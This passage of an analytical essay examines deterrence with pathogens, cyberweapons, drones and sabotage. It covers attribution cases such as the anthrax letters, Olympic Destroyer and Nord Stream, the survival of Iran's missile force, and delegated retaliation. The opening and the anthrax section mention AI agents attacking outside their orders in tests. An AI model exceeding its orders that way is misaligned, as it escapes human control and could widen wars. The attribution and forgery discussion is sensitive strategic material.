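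In a large retaliatory force, even a rare error would be likely to happen at least once. If each of 5,000 agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking something outside its orders, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99 percent. One such attack on a neutral country or a nuclear command system could widen a war that both governments were trying to limit. In wartime the enemy would also try to deceive the agents, which nobody did in these tests.

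Csernatoni wants defence ministries to act before swarms of AI agents enter their chains of command. The United States and Britain already require appropriate human oversight of autonomous weapons, but development continues. Anthropic said in September that developers based in Russia had used Claude to write software for an autonomous swarm of attack drones, and it banned their accounts, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*.

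### Limiting the damage, stopping it and bargaining over it

A state that is hurting an enemy can offer to stop in return for concessions. The offer is worth something only if the state can stop the harm and the enemy believes it will.

| | Can the user limit the damage? | Can the user stop it? | Can the user bargain over stopping it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious pathogen | Very little | No | Only by offering a vaccine or treatment |
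| Computer worm | Partly | Sometimes | Yes, if the user can restore the data |
| Drone swarm | Mostly | Yes, by launching no more | Yes |
| Targeted sabotage | Mostly | Usually | Yes, but its promises are hard to check |

A government that had released a pathogen might offer its enemy the vaccine, but the enemy would have to trust the vaccine and distribute it in time. If cases were doubling every five days, they would multiply by about 2.6 during each week of negotiation. Meanwhile, the disease might have reached countries outside the talks.

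Careful designers can limit what a worm damages even if it spreads widely, as Stuxnet's makers did. They can also build in a way to stop it, but the victim may find that mechanism first. In May 2017 a British researcher halted WannaCry, a worm that Western governments attribute to North Korea, by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading. People will pay ransomware gangs to undo digital damage, but NotPetya's victims could not buy a recovery because the attackers had no working key.

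Drones are easier to bargain over, since a government can launch fewer. In March 2025 Russia and Ukraine agreed to pause attacks on each other's energy facilities for 30 days, though each soon accused the other of breaking the agreement. An autonomous swarm might miss an order to turn back if the enemy jammed its communications, but it would run out of power within hours.

A state that uses targeted sabotage can attack one site and leave the rest alone. It can also promise to withdraw from its enemy's networks, but the enemy cannot reliably confirm that it has done so. If the state has already burned out a power transformer, it can offer not to attack another, but it cannot undo the damage.

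Nobody can recall a nuclear missile in flight either, but a nuclear state can fire one or two, hold back the rest, and still threaten devastation while offering to stop. A state that has released a contagious pathogen has no comparable way to hold anything back.

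## Can the victim of a covert attack tell who did it?

A state that expects its attack to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act on it. Radar can show where a missile came from, but after a disease outbreak or a power grid failure, the victim may not know whether it was attacked. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) distinguishes three mistakes a victim can make: missing a real attack, seeing an attack that never happened, and blaming the wrong attacker.

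### From detection to persuasion

The victim must first notice the attack. Iran did not recognise Stuxnet as a cyberattack until outside researchers found the worm. False alarms happen too. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

The victim then has to identify the people who carried out the attack and link them to a government. *Honing Cyber Attribution* points out that states can hide their role by having outsiders do the work. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, explain that uncertainty tends to grow as an investigation moves from technical questions to political ones. Investigators may be able to tell from log files how an intruder got in, but they have to use judgement to work out why.

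Finally, the victim has to convince others, such as its allies and its own parliament. According to *Understanding transnational attribution*, governments often rely on intelligence they will not share, which leaves lasting doubts about how they reached their findings.

An attacker who expects the victim to fail at any one of these steps can hope to escape punishment. If the victim had a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each step, given success at the ones before, its chance of completing all four would be about 66 percent. That is close to the illustrative sabotage force's value of 0.7 for *a*, the chance of identification and punishment. A victim could skip the last step and retaliate without convincing anyone, but it might look like the aggressor if it ruined another country on evidence it would not show. The victim's skill at attribution also deters an attacker only if the attacker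 knows about it, so a secret method of tracing attacks helps only with punishment afterward.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk and in the American post

The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a nearby military institute, but several American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible during the 1980s. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, and two years later a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the institute on the same day. The case took so long partly because the Soviet government controlled the evidence. The victim of an attack would have its own patients and medical records to study, so it should be able to work out what happened sooner.

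The United States had that advantage in 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and infected 17 others. Officials at first suggested that the earliest known victim might have caught the disease naturally. The letters contained Islamist slogans, and some commentators suspected Iraq. The FBI spent years investigating a scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom it later cleared. In 2008 it concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

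Alley and colleagues (2020) report in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* that the investigation of the 2001 anthrax attacks lasted nearly a decade and cost $100 million. Even then, the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. Part of the difficulty was that sequencing the attack strain's genome well enough would have cost $500,000 at the time. The price has since fallen sharply.

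False accusations make it harder to convince others that a real attack has happened. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese officials suggested that the virus might have leaked from a US Army laboratory. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* warns of a "cry wolf effect", in which repeated false alarms make states less willing to respond to a real biological threat.

### Olympic Destroyer and Nord Stream

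On 9 February 2018 malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the website and wireless networks of the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony. It was a false-flag operation, intended to make North Korea look guilty. The attackers used North Korean internet addresses, and parts of the code resembled the work of North Korean hackers. About two weeks later, American officials told the *Washington Post* that Russian military intelligence was responsible. In March the security company Kaspersky showed that the attackers had forged one of the main technical links to North Korea. The charges American prosecutors brought over NotPetya in October 2020 also covered the Olympic attack. Russia denies involvement.

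On 26 September 2022 explosions ruptured three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, built to carry Russian gas to Germany under the Baltic Sea. Seismologists recorded the blasts, and Swedish investigators confirmed traces of explosives within two months. Many people in the West suspected Russia, while Russia blamed Britain and the United States. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without naming a culprit. German investigators came to suspect a group of Ukrainians who had used a chartered yacht. In 2025 Italy arrested one suspect and sent him to Germany, while a Polish court refused to hand over another. Ukraine's government denies ordering the attack.

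| Case | Time to establish what happened | Time to name a culprit | Confidence reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 13 years until the official admission | 13 years | High |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | A few weeks | Nearly 7 years | FBI sure, but no trial and inconclusive science |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | Hours | About 2 weeks unofficially, 32 months for charges | High |
| Nord Stream, 2022 | About a day, with proof within 2 months | Nearly 2 years to the first arrest warrant | Named suspects, but a disputed government role |

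Victims noticed the digital attack on the Olympics and the explosions almost at once, whereas a deliberate outbreak of disease can be mistaken for a natural one. Tracing the physical sabotage to a government was not much easier than tracing the anthrax to a scientist. Investigators traced the Olympic attack fastest, probably because American intelligence was already watching the Russian unit responsible.

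### Can investigators trace engineered DNA?

Genetic engineers can build the same thing in many ways, and their choices depend on training, habit and equipment. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis et al., 2020) calls the resulting pattern a "methodological signature". In 2018 a machine learning system that looked for such signatures identified the right laboratory 48 percent of the time. By 2020 the best system was right 70 percent of the time, choosing among more than a thousand laboratories.

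A public contest that year raised the accuracy of attribution again. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) describes how 299 teams tried to match plasmids, small loops of DNA used in genetic engineering, to the laboratories that made them. The data covered 81,833 plasmids and 1,314 laboratory categories. The winning team's first guess was right for 81.9 percent of the test plasmids, and the right answer was among its top ten guesses for 94.9 percent. Averaging the predictions of the four prizewinners raised these figures to 83.1 and 95.1 percent.

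These plasmids came from a well-organised public collection whose contributors were identified, and a secret weapons laboratory would not contribute to it. The contest also put every laboratory with fewer than ten plasmids into a single category, so the systems could not tell those laboratories apart. *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo and Soares, 2021) reports that a system trained on a tenth of the sequences included the right laboratory in its top ten guesses 76 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent normally. Investigators may therefore be able to work with less data, but they would still need some.

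The systems may be more useful for ruling laboratories out, which could help an innocent government clear its name. To be 99 percent sure of including the right laboratory, the combined system in the contest had to list 177 laboratories. Three of the four prizewinning systems also gave misleading probabilities, which would be a serious flaw in evidence for a decision about war. Their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points.

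Investigators might first have to show that an organism is engineered. *Synsor* describes a tool for this. In tests on 517 stretches of DNA from natural yeast, the tool wrongly flagged 16 as engineered, with at least three in each of the four yeast datasets. A few flagged stretches would therefore not prove that someone had tampered with an organism.

A newer idea is to mark DNA as an AI model writes it. Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, used a secret key to slightly bias two models' choices, leaving a statistical pattern that anyone with the key can detect. Their detector found all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, and they estimate that it would wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of ordinary sequences. It also found nearly all the marked sequences after random edits at a rate of up to 2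 percent of the DNA letters. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove or forge the mark. A government could use a model that doesn't add a watermark, so watermarks are more likely to identify a careless amateur than a state.

### How much should a clue change the victim's mind?

A clue shifts suspicion towards a suspect only if it is more likely to appear when that suspect is guilty. Suppose that the victim begins by putting the chance of guilt at 60 percent for State A, 30 percent for State B and 10 percent for State C. It then finds code that is twice as likely to appear if A is guilty as if either of the others is. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting chance by how likely the clue would be, then divides by the total:

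(0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 75 percent

If all three states were equally able to forge the code and equally likely to leave it, the chance that A did it would stay at 60 percent. The clue could even count in A's favour. If A's hackers are careful and its rivals like to imitate them, the code might be only half as likely to appear when A is guilty as when A is innocent, and the chance that A did it would fall to 43 percent.

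Three independent clues, each twice as likely if A is guilty as if A is innocent, would raise the chance that A is guilty to 92 percent. But if one forger planted all three, the victim would be treating a single deception as three separate pieces of evidence.

### How one state's aggression shields others

Baliga and colleagues built a game-theory model in which several potential attackers face one victim. At most one of them gets a chance to attack. The victim then sees a signal, which may be wrong, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

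The victim retaliates against a suspect if the chance that the suspect is innocent is less than *y*, the value of retaliating expressed as a fraction of the extra cost of hitting an innocent state. If *y* is 0.25, the victim needs to be more than 75 percent sure. An attacker goes ahead if its gain from attacking, *x*, measured against the harm that retaliation would do to it, meets this condition:

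x > Σ [P(s if it attacks) − P(s if nobody attacks)] × r(s)

Here *s* is a signal the victim might see, *P* is the probability of that signal, *r(s)* is the chance that the victim would then retaliate against this attacker, and Σ means the sum over all signals. The attacker cares about how much attacking *increases* its risk of punishment, so it has less to lose by attacking if a nervous victim might punish it anyway after a false alarm.

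Attackers affect one another even if they have no other connection. Suppose the victim finds evidence that is ten times as likely if State B is guilty than if another state is. With the starting suspicions of 60 percent for A, 30 for B and 10 for a third state, the chance that B did it is 81 percent, and the victim retaliates. Now suppose A doubles its rate of attacks and nothing else changes. The same evidence then puts the chance that B did it at only 70 percent, so the victim holds back. B can then attack more often, which makes A a less certain suspect. This feedback is limited because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks compared with the others. If every state doubled its attacks, they would all be as suspect as before.

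Attackers also pose as aggressive states. In the model, an attacker gains most from imitating a state that attacks often and whose attacks the victim can easily detect and identify. Besides posing as North Korean at the Olympics, Russian hackers have used Iranian tools in the Middle East. China's reputation may have protected whoever was behind Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the early 2000s that investigators traced to Chinese internet addresses. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* reports that the hackers stole military helicopter specifications and flight-planning software, and attributes the lack of American retaliation to doubts about who they were. This fits the model but does not prove it, since Washington could have had other reasons not to retaliate.

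### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues use an invented example to illustrate how better detection can backfire. In it, Israel and Saudi Arabia might attack Iran. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent, so an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli 76 percent of the time, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

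Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now more likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Some of these extra attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to about 62 percent. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and both Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

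Demanding more certainty can also backfire. In another example, the United States learns to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. The snippet appears in only a quarter of attacks. When it is missing, American officials are less sure that North Korea is to blame and retaliate less often. As a result, North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

Other improvements always help in the model, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks without blaming more innocent states. A victim also does better if it can commit in advance to retaliating more after some signals than it would later want to, though the best policy may be to retaliate less when the evidence is very ambiguous. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues argue that the United States should not answer every cyberattack with a heavy blow or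 concentrate only on China and Russia, partly because that focus would embolden others.

The model assumes that attackers know how good the victim's detection is, which is doubtful when detection depends on secret intelligence. It also leaves out any further exchange of attacks. But its rule for retaliation matters a great deal for assured destruction, because ruining the wrong country would be an enormous mistake. If *y* were only 0.05, the victim would have to be more than 95 percent sure of the suspect's guilt before retaliating. If it started out 60 percent sure, it would need evidence nearly 13 times as likely to appear if the suspect were guilty as if the suspect were innocent.

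### Do governments wait for proof?

Rid and Buchanan think attribution is more achievable than such examples suggest. They call it "what states make of it", because governments decide how much effort to invest and when the evidence is good enough to act. Investigators work far harder on a devastating attack than on a minor one, and a single mistake can expose the intruder. Governments can also combine technical clues with intercepted messages, informants and knowledge of who had a motive, which are harder to forge than a few lines of code. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, agrees that states have become better at attribution and have traced much of the significant activity. The American agencies' public statement on Volt Typhoon is a later example.

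An attacker considering a ruinous attack would have to take this seriously. The illustrative nuclear force would still threaten about 1.1U with only a 30 percent chance of identification and punishment. The sabotage force fell well short of U even with perfect attribution. Poor attribution therefore most undermines threats that are already weak.

But Rid and Buchanan stress that good attribution takes time, and that political decisions may come before it is finished. A capable attacker makes fewer mistakes, and few of the victim's investigators may have the skill to find them. They add that states may stop fearing exposure if it has no real consequences.

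AI could help both attackers and investigators. An attacker could have a model rewrite its code in a rival's style, remove language mistakes that would reveal its nationality, or test a forgery against public tracing tools until they identified the wrong culprit. If many laboratories designed DNA with the same model, their individual habits might become harder to detect. Investigators could use AI to search logs and compare malware far faster than people can. They could also update a tracing system quickly during a crisis, since one prizewinning system in the DNA contest took less than an hour to train and run on an ordinary processor. AI seems likely to make technical clues easier to analyse but also easier to fake, which would make spies and intercepted messages more valuable.

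### Wars provoked by a third party

A state might attack one rival in another's name and hope that the two fight each other. Nuclear strategists called this a catalytic war. In the example with three suspects, C is the least suspected, so it can most easily avoid blame. If C forged evidence that the victim believed was ten times as likely to appear if A were guilty as if A were innocent, the victim would become about 94 percent confident that A did it. Retaliation would then deter neither state, because A would be punished for an attack it did not make and C would get what it wanted.

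People with no such plan can cause the same confusion. In 1998 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into American military networks while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators traced the intrusions to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq. The United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi.

A victim that correctly identifies the attacker may still not know whether a government gave the order. Rid and Buchanan recall the same problem after Gavrilo Princip killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria in June 1914. Serbian intelligence officers had helped to arm the assassins, but historians still argue over what Serbia's government knew. Two weeks after the murder, an Austrian investigator reported that he had found no proof that the government was involved. Austria-Hungary, which had other reasons to want to crush Serbia, declared war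 within a month of the murder.

If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, a scientist took the spores from a US Army laboratory without government approval. If he had mailed the spores to another country, perfect DNA tracing would have led investigators to the Army. An AI agent that exceeded its orders, as some have in tests, could likewise leave a trail to a state whose leaders knew nothing about the attack. Those leaders could open their laboratories and records to the victim's investigators, but that would expose the same secrets that a guilty government would want to protect.

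## Would the means of retaliation survive a first strike?

A state that knows who attacked it still needs the means to retaliate, and a careful attacker will try to destroy those means first. In the formula for expected retaliation, *s* is the share of the retaliatory force that survives.

There are five main ways to protect a force. Hardening puts it behind concrete or rock. Movement makes the enemy's information out of date, and dispersal spreads the force over many sites. Concealment keeps the enemy from finding it, and rapid rebuilding replaces what the enemy destroys. A Polaris submarine combined movement with concealment, while a missile in a silo relied mostly on hardening.

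| Force | What its survival mainly relies on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen stocks | Concealment | An informer or a lucky search |
| Drones hidden near their targets | Concealment | An informer or a routine inspection |
| Drones and missiles at home | Hardening, movement and dispersal | Repeated strikes and blocked tunnels |
| Pre-positioned access | Staying unnoticed | Software updates, new equipment or a network search |
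| Factories | Rebuilding | Further strikes |

### What survived in Iran

The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best recent test of a non-nuclear force under attack. In five weeks the United States struck more than 12,300 targets. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues report in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that American intelligence still thought about half of Iran's missile launchers and half of its drone force were intact. Iran had spent decades preparing tunnels and caves for its launchers, and its crews often fired and moved away in time.

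Israel counted only 20 to 25 percent of the launchers as operational, because it left out those buried or trapped underground. A launcher behind a collapsed entrance has survived but can't fire until someone digs it out, so the Israeli count is the better guide to *s* in the short term. Weapons also need crews. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* relays an Israeli military claim that some missile soldiers refused to go to launch sites for fear of air strikes. By 19 March the Pentagon said Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90 percent, though Iran may also have been saving weapons.

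A ceasefire began in early April, and in May American intelligence estimated that Iran had kept about 70 percent of its mobile launchers, according to The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*. Iran had also regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

Factories are harder to protect because they are large, cannot move and need a steady supply of power and parts. The White House said the campaign had damaged or destroyed two-thirds of Iran's production sites. According to Ynetnews, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, told Congress that the campaign had destroyed 90 percent of Iran's defence industry and that Iran could not recover "for years". Intelligence sources disagreed. *Iran Rebuilding Military Industrial Base Faster than Expected, Already Producing Drones* (Cohen and Bertrand,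 2026) reports that Iran restarted some drone production during the ceasefire and might fully restore its attack-drone force within six months.

Even if the faster estimate is right, Iran did this rebuilding after the bombing had stopped. A government that planned to retaliate with newly built drones would depend on its attacker allowing a similar pause.

### Why hiding places can fail together

Iran's enemies could find the entrances to its tunnels and still struggle to destroy what was inside. A state could also keep a pathogen stock in a tunnel, but the guards and construction might attract attention to a weapon that the Biological Weapons Convention forbids. Drones hidden in a rival's territory, as in Operation Spiderweb, cannot have visible fortifications. A state would probably lose either the pathogens or the drones once its enemy found them.

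Suppose a state has ten caches, and its enemy has an independent 50 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of losing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. Now add a 20 percent chance that one defector or one network breach reveals every cache:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ = about 20 percent

The average number of surviving caches falls only from five to four, so *s* drops from 0.5 to 0.4. But the chance that no cache survives rises about two hundredfold. Adding ten more caches would barely reduce that chance if the same defector knew about all twenty.

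An enemy could also wait for a breach of secrecy and attack before the owner noticed it. If the chance of a breach is 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40 percent.

Koblentz warns that secrecy is a cheap way to protect a force, but that it could be lost on a massive scale and without warning. He names three senior defectors from weapons programmes. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a major Soviet biological weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, went to the United States in 1992, and Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction, fled to Jordan in 1995. A defector who identifies a state's pathogens also helps its enemy prepare vaccines and treatments, which lowers *p*, the share of the surviving force that gets through, as well as *s*.

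A state could reduce the risk of losing all its caches by dividing them between two groups of people who know nothing about each other. If each group has five caches and an independent 20 percent chance of betrayal, the chance of losing everything falls to about 5 percent. But extreme secrecy can prevent leaders from controlling their own weapons. Koblentz describes how CIA scientists kept a small stock of toxins after Nixon had ordered all such agents destroyed. A congressional investigation exposed the stock in 1975.

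Missile submarines also depend on concealment, but they keep moving, so a spy's report of where one was last week does not reveal where it is now.

### How long does network access last?

Pre-positioned access can disappear without an enemy attack. A company may install an update that closes the flaw the intruder used, replace an old computer or notice the intrusion.

RAND researchers Tierney, Wilson and colleagues tried to measure part of this decay for the US Marine Corps in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*. They studied 233 software flaws, most of which hackers had exploited before a fix existed. For each flaw, they measured the time from the last major update before its discovery to the release of a fix. The average was 1,115 days for the systems that run companies' daily business and 1,078 days for consumer network equipment, such as home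 routers. Other kinds of software had shorter averages.

The researchers also looked at how often suppliers issue minor updates, any of which might close a flaw. The average gap between updates ranged from 20 days for phones to 178 days for industrial control systems. This suggests that access to a power station's controls might outlast access to an official's phone, though many operators install updates late.

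These figures are rough. The researchers seldom knew when a flaw first appeared, so they used the date of the previous major update instead. Their sample also leaves out flaws that nobody has found, which may last longer. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes another RAND dataset and reports that such flaws can go undetected for years. An intruder who has stolen passwords may also keep access after the original flaw is gone, which could help explain why Volt Typhoon's access to American networks lasted so long.

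Tierney and colleagues estimate that keeping at least five cyberweapons working for five years would cost between $125 million and $375 million, or roughly $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. If a ruinous attack needed a different weapon for each of 300 sites, the cost would be $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion a year. A great power could afford that, and could save money by using one weapon against many sites that run the same software, but then a single software update might block the weapon at all of them.

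### The pressure to strike early

A government that expects to lose its access to a rival's networks may be tempted to attack before that happens. The temptation would be greatest in a crisis, when the rival is likely to search its networks more thoroughly. Suppose a month of searching would remove 60 percent of a state's footholds. If the state waited that month and war came anyway, it could attack only 40 percent of its original targets. The rival might foresee the early attack and strike even sooner.

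This pressure is probably weaker than the pressure on a state that fears losing its nuclear missiles. Losing a foothold in a power company doesn't leave a country defenceless. An early attack also uses up much of the access, because victims start looking for the intruder. Smeets suggests in *A Matter of Time* that the short life of cyberweapons may help explain why states have deployed fewer of them than spying tools. If so, it might discourage states from relying on such weapons in the first place. Smeets also argues that this short life favours great powers.

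AI could speed up the decay by helping companies find and fix flaws. But it could also make lost access cheaper to replace, as GPT-6.2 Astra's quick and cheap runs through AISI's hardened test network suggest. If AI became as effective against real infrastructure, a state might not need to hide footholds for years, because it could break in again after an attack. Its ability to retaliate would then depend on regaining access quickly, and the computers and network connections it needed to do so would become obvious targets for a first strike.

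### Will AI find hidden forces or help to hide them?

Trinkunas and Lin warn that AI-enabled surveillance could expose mobile nuclear forces. The same risk applies to drone launchers, and perhaps to hidden caches if AI could link purchases, phone signals and unusual journeys.

Edward Geist takes the opposite view in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that total awareness is unattainable because of basic limits on reasoning under uncertainty, and that forces can still escape detection by moving and by exploiting ambiguity and complex surroundings. AI could help them through what he calls "fog-of-war machines". A review in Insight Turkey describes these as whole systems of deception that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar tricks to overload the enemy. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) notes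 that such deception could allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

Suppose that ten caches are hidden among 10,000 similar buildings. An AI system flags 90 percent of the caches but also 1 percent of the other buildings, which gives nine real targets and about 100 false ones. Only 8 percent of the flagged buildings are caches. If a better system cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent, almost half of the flagged buildings are caches. But if the defender then sets up 100 convincing decoys, the system flags 90 of those too, and the share falls back to 8 percent.

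The attacker could strike every flagged site, including those that held no cache, but there would be only a 35 percent chance that it had found all ten caches. A nuclear state could find this reassuring, since one surviving submarine might be enough to inflict unacceptable damage, but a single cache of drones would fall far short of that. One surviving stock of a contagious pathogen might be enough, though its owner would still face the problems of blowback and unpredictable effects.

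Iran's experience so far gives Geist some support, because many launchers survived against enemies with advanced sensors and control of the air. But rock also protected those launchers, so their survival is weaker evidence that a force relying only on concealment would survive. Decoys do little against a defector who knows which sites are real.

### Who retaliates if the leaders are dead?

A force can survive an attack and still fail to retaliate if nobody is left to give the order. The campaign that left so many Iranian launchers intact also killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and other senior officials. Israel said Iranian commanders moved into mobile command posts after it bombed their fixed ones, and that it then struck one of the mobile posts (Iran International, *Israel says it struck IRGC ground forces base, mobile command post*, 2026).

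One solution is to delegate the decision to retaliate in advance, as Iraq did with its hidden missiles in 1991. The Soviet Union built a partly automated version called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Horowitz (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that accounts differ on how it worked. In most accounts, the system would detect a nuclear attack, try to contact the Soviet General Staff, and pass launch authority to local commanders if no one answered.

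Delegation can make a threat more believable as well as more likely to survive. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment in which British members of parliament and members of the public read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack if Britain came to Estonia's aid. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. Leaders might behave differently in a real crisis. Lonergan argues that automation can weaken deterrence, because an enemy must also believe that it will be safe if it complies.

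Iran may have shown the risk of delegating to people. The Jerusalem Post reported that drones hit the port of Duqm on 1 March, injuring a worker in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said this was "not our choice". Ada Derana's *Iran FM* (2026) reports him as saying that military units had become isolated and were following general instructions given in advance.

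Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* doubts that Iranian units were acting alone, since Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates on the first day. This objection isn't decisive, because units following a prepared plan could have launched a coordinated attack without new orders. But Iran also had an obvious reason to deny attacking a mediator on purpose.

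Dispersing a force across more sites helps protect it, but makes accidental war more likely if each site can act alone. Suppose the commanders of ten sites have orders to retaliate if they lose contact with the capital. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of losing contact during a crisis for some harmless reason, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one will.

Machines would not necessarily be safer. Horowitz describes automation bias, in which people trust a system too much and stop looking for its errors. He thinks this is most dangerous when a technology is new and people overestimate how well it works. Stanislav Petrov prevented a possible disaster in 1983 by distrusting his computer. An automated system for responding to cyber or biological attacks would also have more ambiguous evidence than one for responding to nuclear attacks.

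Horowitz argues that nuclear states are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they doubt that their forces would survive a first strike. If the same is true of other weapons, states that rely on secret caches or on network access that decays over time would have strong reasons to automate retaliation. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not cover pathogens, drones or cyberattacks. Horowitz proposes a separate agreement to share information about incidents with autonomous military systems, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea.

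## Can a state reveal such a weapon without spoiling it?

Hiding a weapon protects it from a first strike, but an enemy that does not know about the weapon has no reason to fear it. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine and fails to announce it in time to deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) points out that announcing the machine would not have made it less effective. Some real weapons, however, stop working once the target learns how they work.

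Green and Long call these weapons clandestine capabilities. A new tank still works after an opponent learns about it, but North Korea could fix the weaknesses that the United States has allegedly used to disable its missiles through hacking and electronic interference. In the 1960s American forces became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret so that the Soviet Union wouldn't make its submarines quieter. A spy ring later revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

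### When do states reveal a secret capability?

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, a study of peacetime rivalries, Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they have other ways of doing the same job and the rival might struggle to counter it. A state with alternatives loses less if the rival counters one of them.

According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme in the 1980s, called CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. It could have been extremely valuable in a war, but the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily had it learned of them, so the United States kept the programme secret.

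In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. The release revealed that the United States could listen to Soviet air defence crews, but that ability was hardly unique. Changing procedures and encryption would also have been expensive for the Soviet Union, and its air defence force was likely to resist the changes. Green and Long partly infer American motives here, so the cases illustrate their theory better than they test it.

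Secrecy has military drawbacks too. In *Article Review 145*, a review of the longer study, Holmes (2020) warns that a secret weapon may perform badly, or not work at all, if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Secrecy can also leave a government's own planners uninformed. Green and Long describe war games in which secret weapons appear as "magic pixie dust" that participants have to trust.

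### Drones, network access and pathogens

The table applies Green and Long's two questions to the weapons considered so far.

| Threat | Could the state replace it? | How quickly could a rival counter it? | What could the state safely show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones at home | Yes, by building more | Slowly, by buying more defences | Numbers, range and tests |
| Drones hidden near their targets | With difficulty | Within days, by searching | Almost nothing |
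| Access to a rival's networks | Only if it has other ways in | Often within days of learning the flaw | General skill, but not the way in |
| A pathogen | Only with a different agent | Months or years for a new vaccine, less for masks | Nothing without admitting a treaty violation |

Drones based at home are the easiest to reveal. Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, note that governments let rivals judge their weapons through parades, air shows and missile tests. A rival that sees 10,000 drones on parade learns roughly how many interceptors it needs, but it still has to buy them.

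If a state threatens to use a particular software flaw, the victim will repair it. Neuman and Poznansky explain that if a state threatened to attack the flood gates of a particular dam, the owner could secure the controls or disconnect them from the internet. The state could avoid this by not naming its targets, but the enemy would then have less idea of what it stood to lose.

Koblentz argues that secrecy undercuts deterrence with biological weapons, because the details that would make a threat believable would also help the enemy prepare. He cites political scientist Robert Pape's view that strategies that depend on surprise have "no coercive value". He also quotes a nineteenth-century newspaper's remark that knives and sword canes are useless for defence and "fit only for attack".

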